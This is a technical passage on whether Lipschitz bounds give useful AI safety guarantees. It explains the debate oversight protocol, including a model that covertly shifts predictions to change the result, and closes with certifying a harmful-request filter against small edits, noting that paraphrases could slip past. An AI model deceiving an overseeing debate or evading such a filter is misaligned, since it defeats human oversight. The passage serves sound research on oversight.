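Newhouse and colleagues also list AI safety protocols among the uses of Lipschitz certificates, citing the debate method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). But the Lipschitz condition in that paper applies to the procedure that the debate is meant to check, not to a neural network.

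In the debate, one AI model carries out a long procedure, such as reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and a second model looks for mistakes. Some steps require human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. The first model predicts how likely a person is to say yes at each of these steps. If the second model disputes a prediction, people judge only that step.

The first model could shift every prediction by an amount too small to detect, and together these shifts could change the result. The proof therefore assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most δ, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ.

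The constant K depends on how the procedure combines the judgments. Suppose it asks for T judgments. If the result is "yes" only when all T answers are yes, and people are almost certain to say yes each time, K is about T. If the result follows the majority and each answer has a 90 percent chance of being yes, that chance must fall to about 50 percent to change the result, so K is only about 2.5 for any T.

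The number of human judgments needed to settle a dispute grows as K². For a procedure with T steps, this saves work only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. The published constants are also so large that, even with K = 1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol would take about 20 million human judgments to settle one dispute. Their result shows how the number of judgments grows, but the protocol isn't ready to use.

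Later papers have similar conditions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires the honest model to split a problem into parts in a stable way, so that the conclusion stays likely even if no single part is certain. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one AI model instead of two and, in one setting, assumes that changing a small fraction of the answers does not change the result. None of these conditions requires the AI models themselves to have a small Lipschitz bound, and such a bound would not be enough to satisfy them.

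### What a useful guarantee would need

A useful guarantee needs a property that people care about and a distance measure under which changes that ought not to matter are small. It also needs a Lipschitz bound small enough to protect that property within the chosen distance.

The choice of distance matters. Furuya and colleagues use the earth mover's distance to measure changes to their transformer's context, so replacing one token out of 1,000 counts as only a thousandth of the change from replacing them all in the same way. This suits a property such as the topic of a long document, which should not depend on one word. It is much less suitable for an instruction such as "do not send the email", because the word "not" matters just as much in a long text as in a short one.

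Guaranteeing the behavior of a filter that blocks harmful requests would be a more realistic use of a Lipschitz bound than guaranteeing everything a language model writes. The filter has only two possible outputs, and its designers could measure input changes in character edits. If the score for "block" led by 2.7 and each edit could change the lead by at most 1, no two edits could get the request through. A paraphrase might still pass, because it usually takes far more than two edits.
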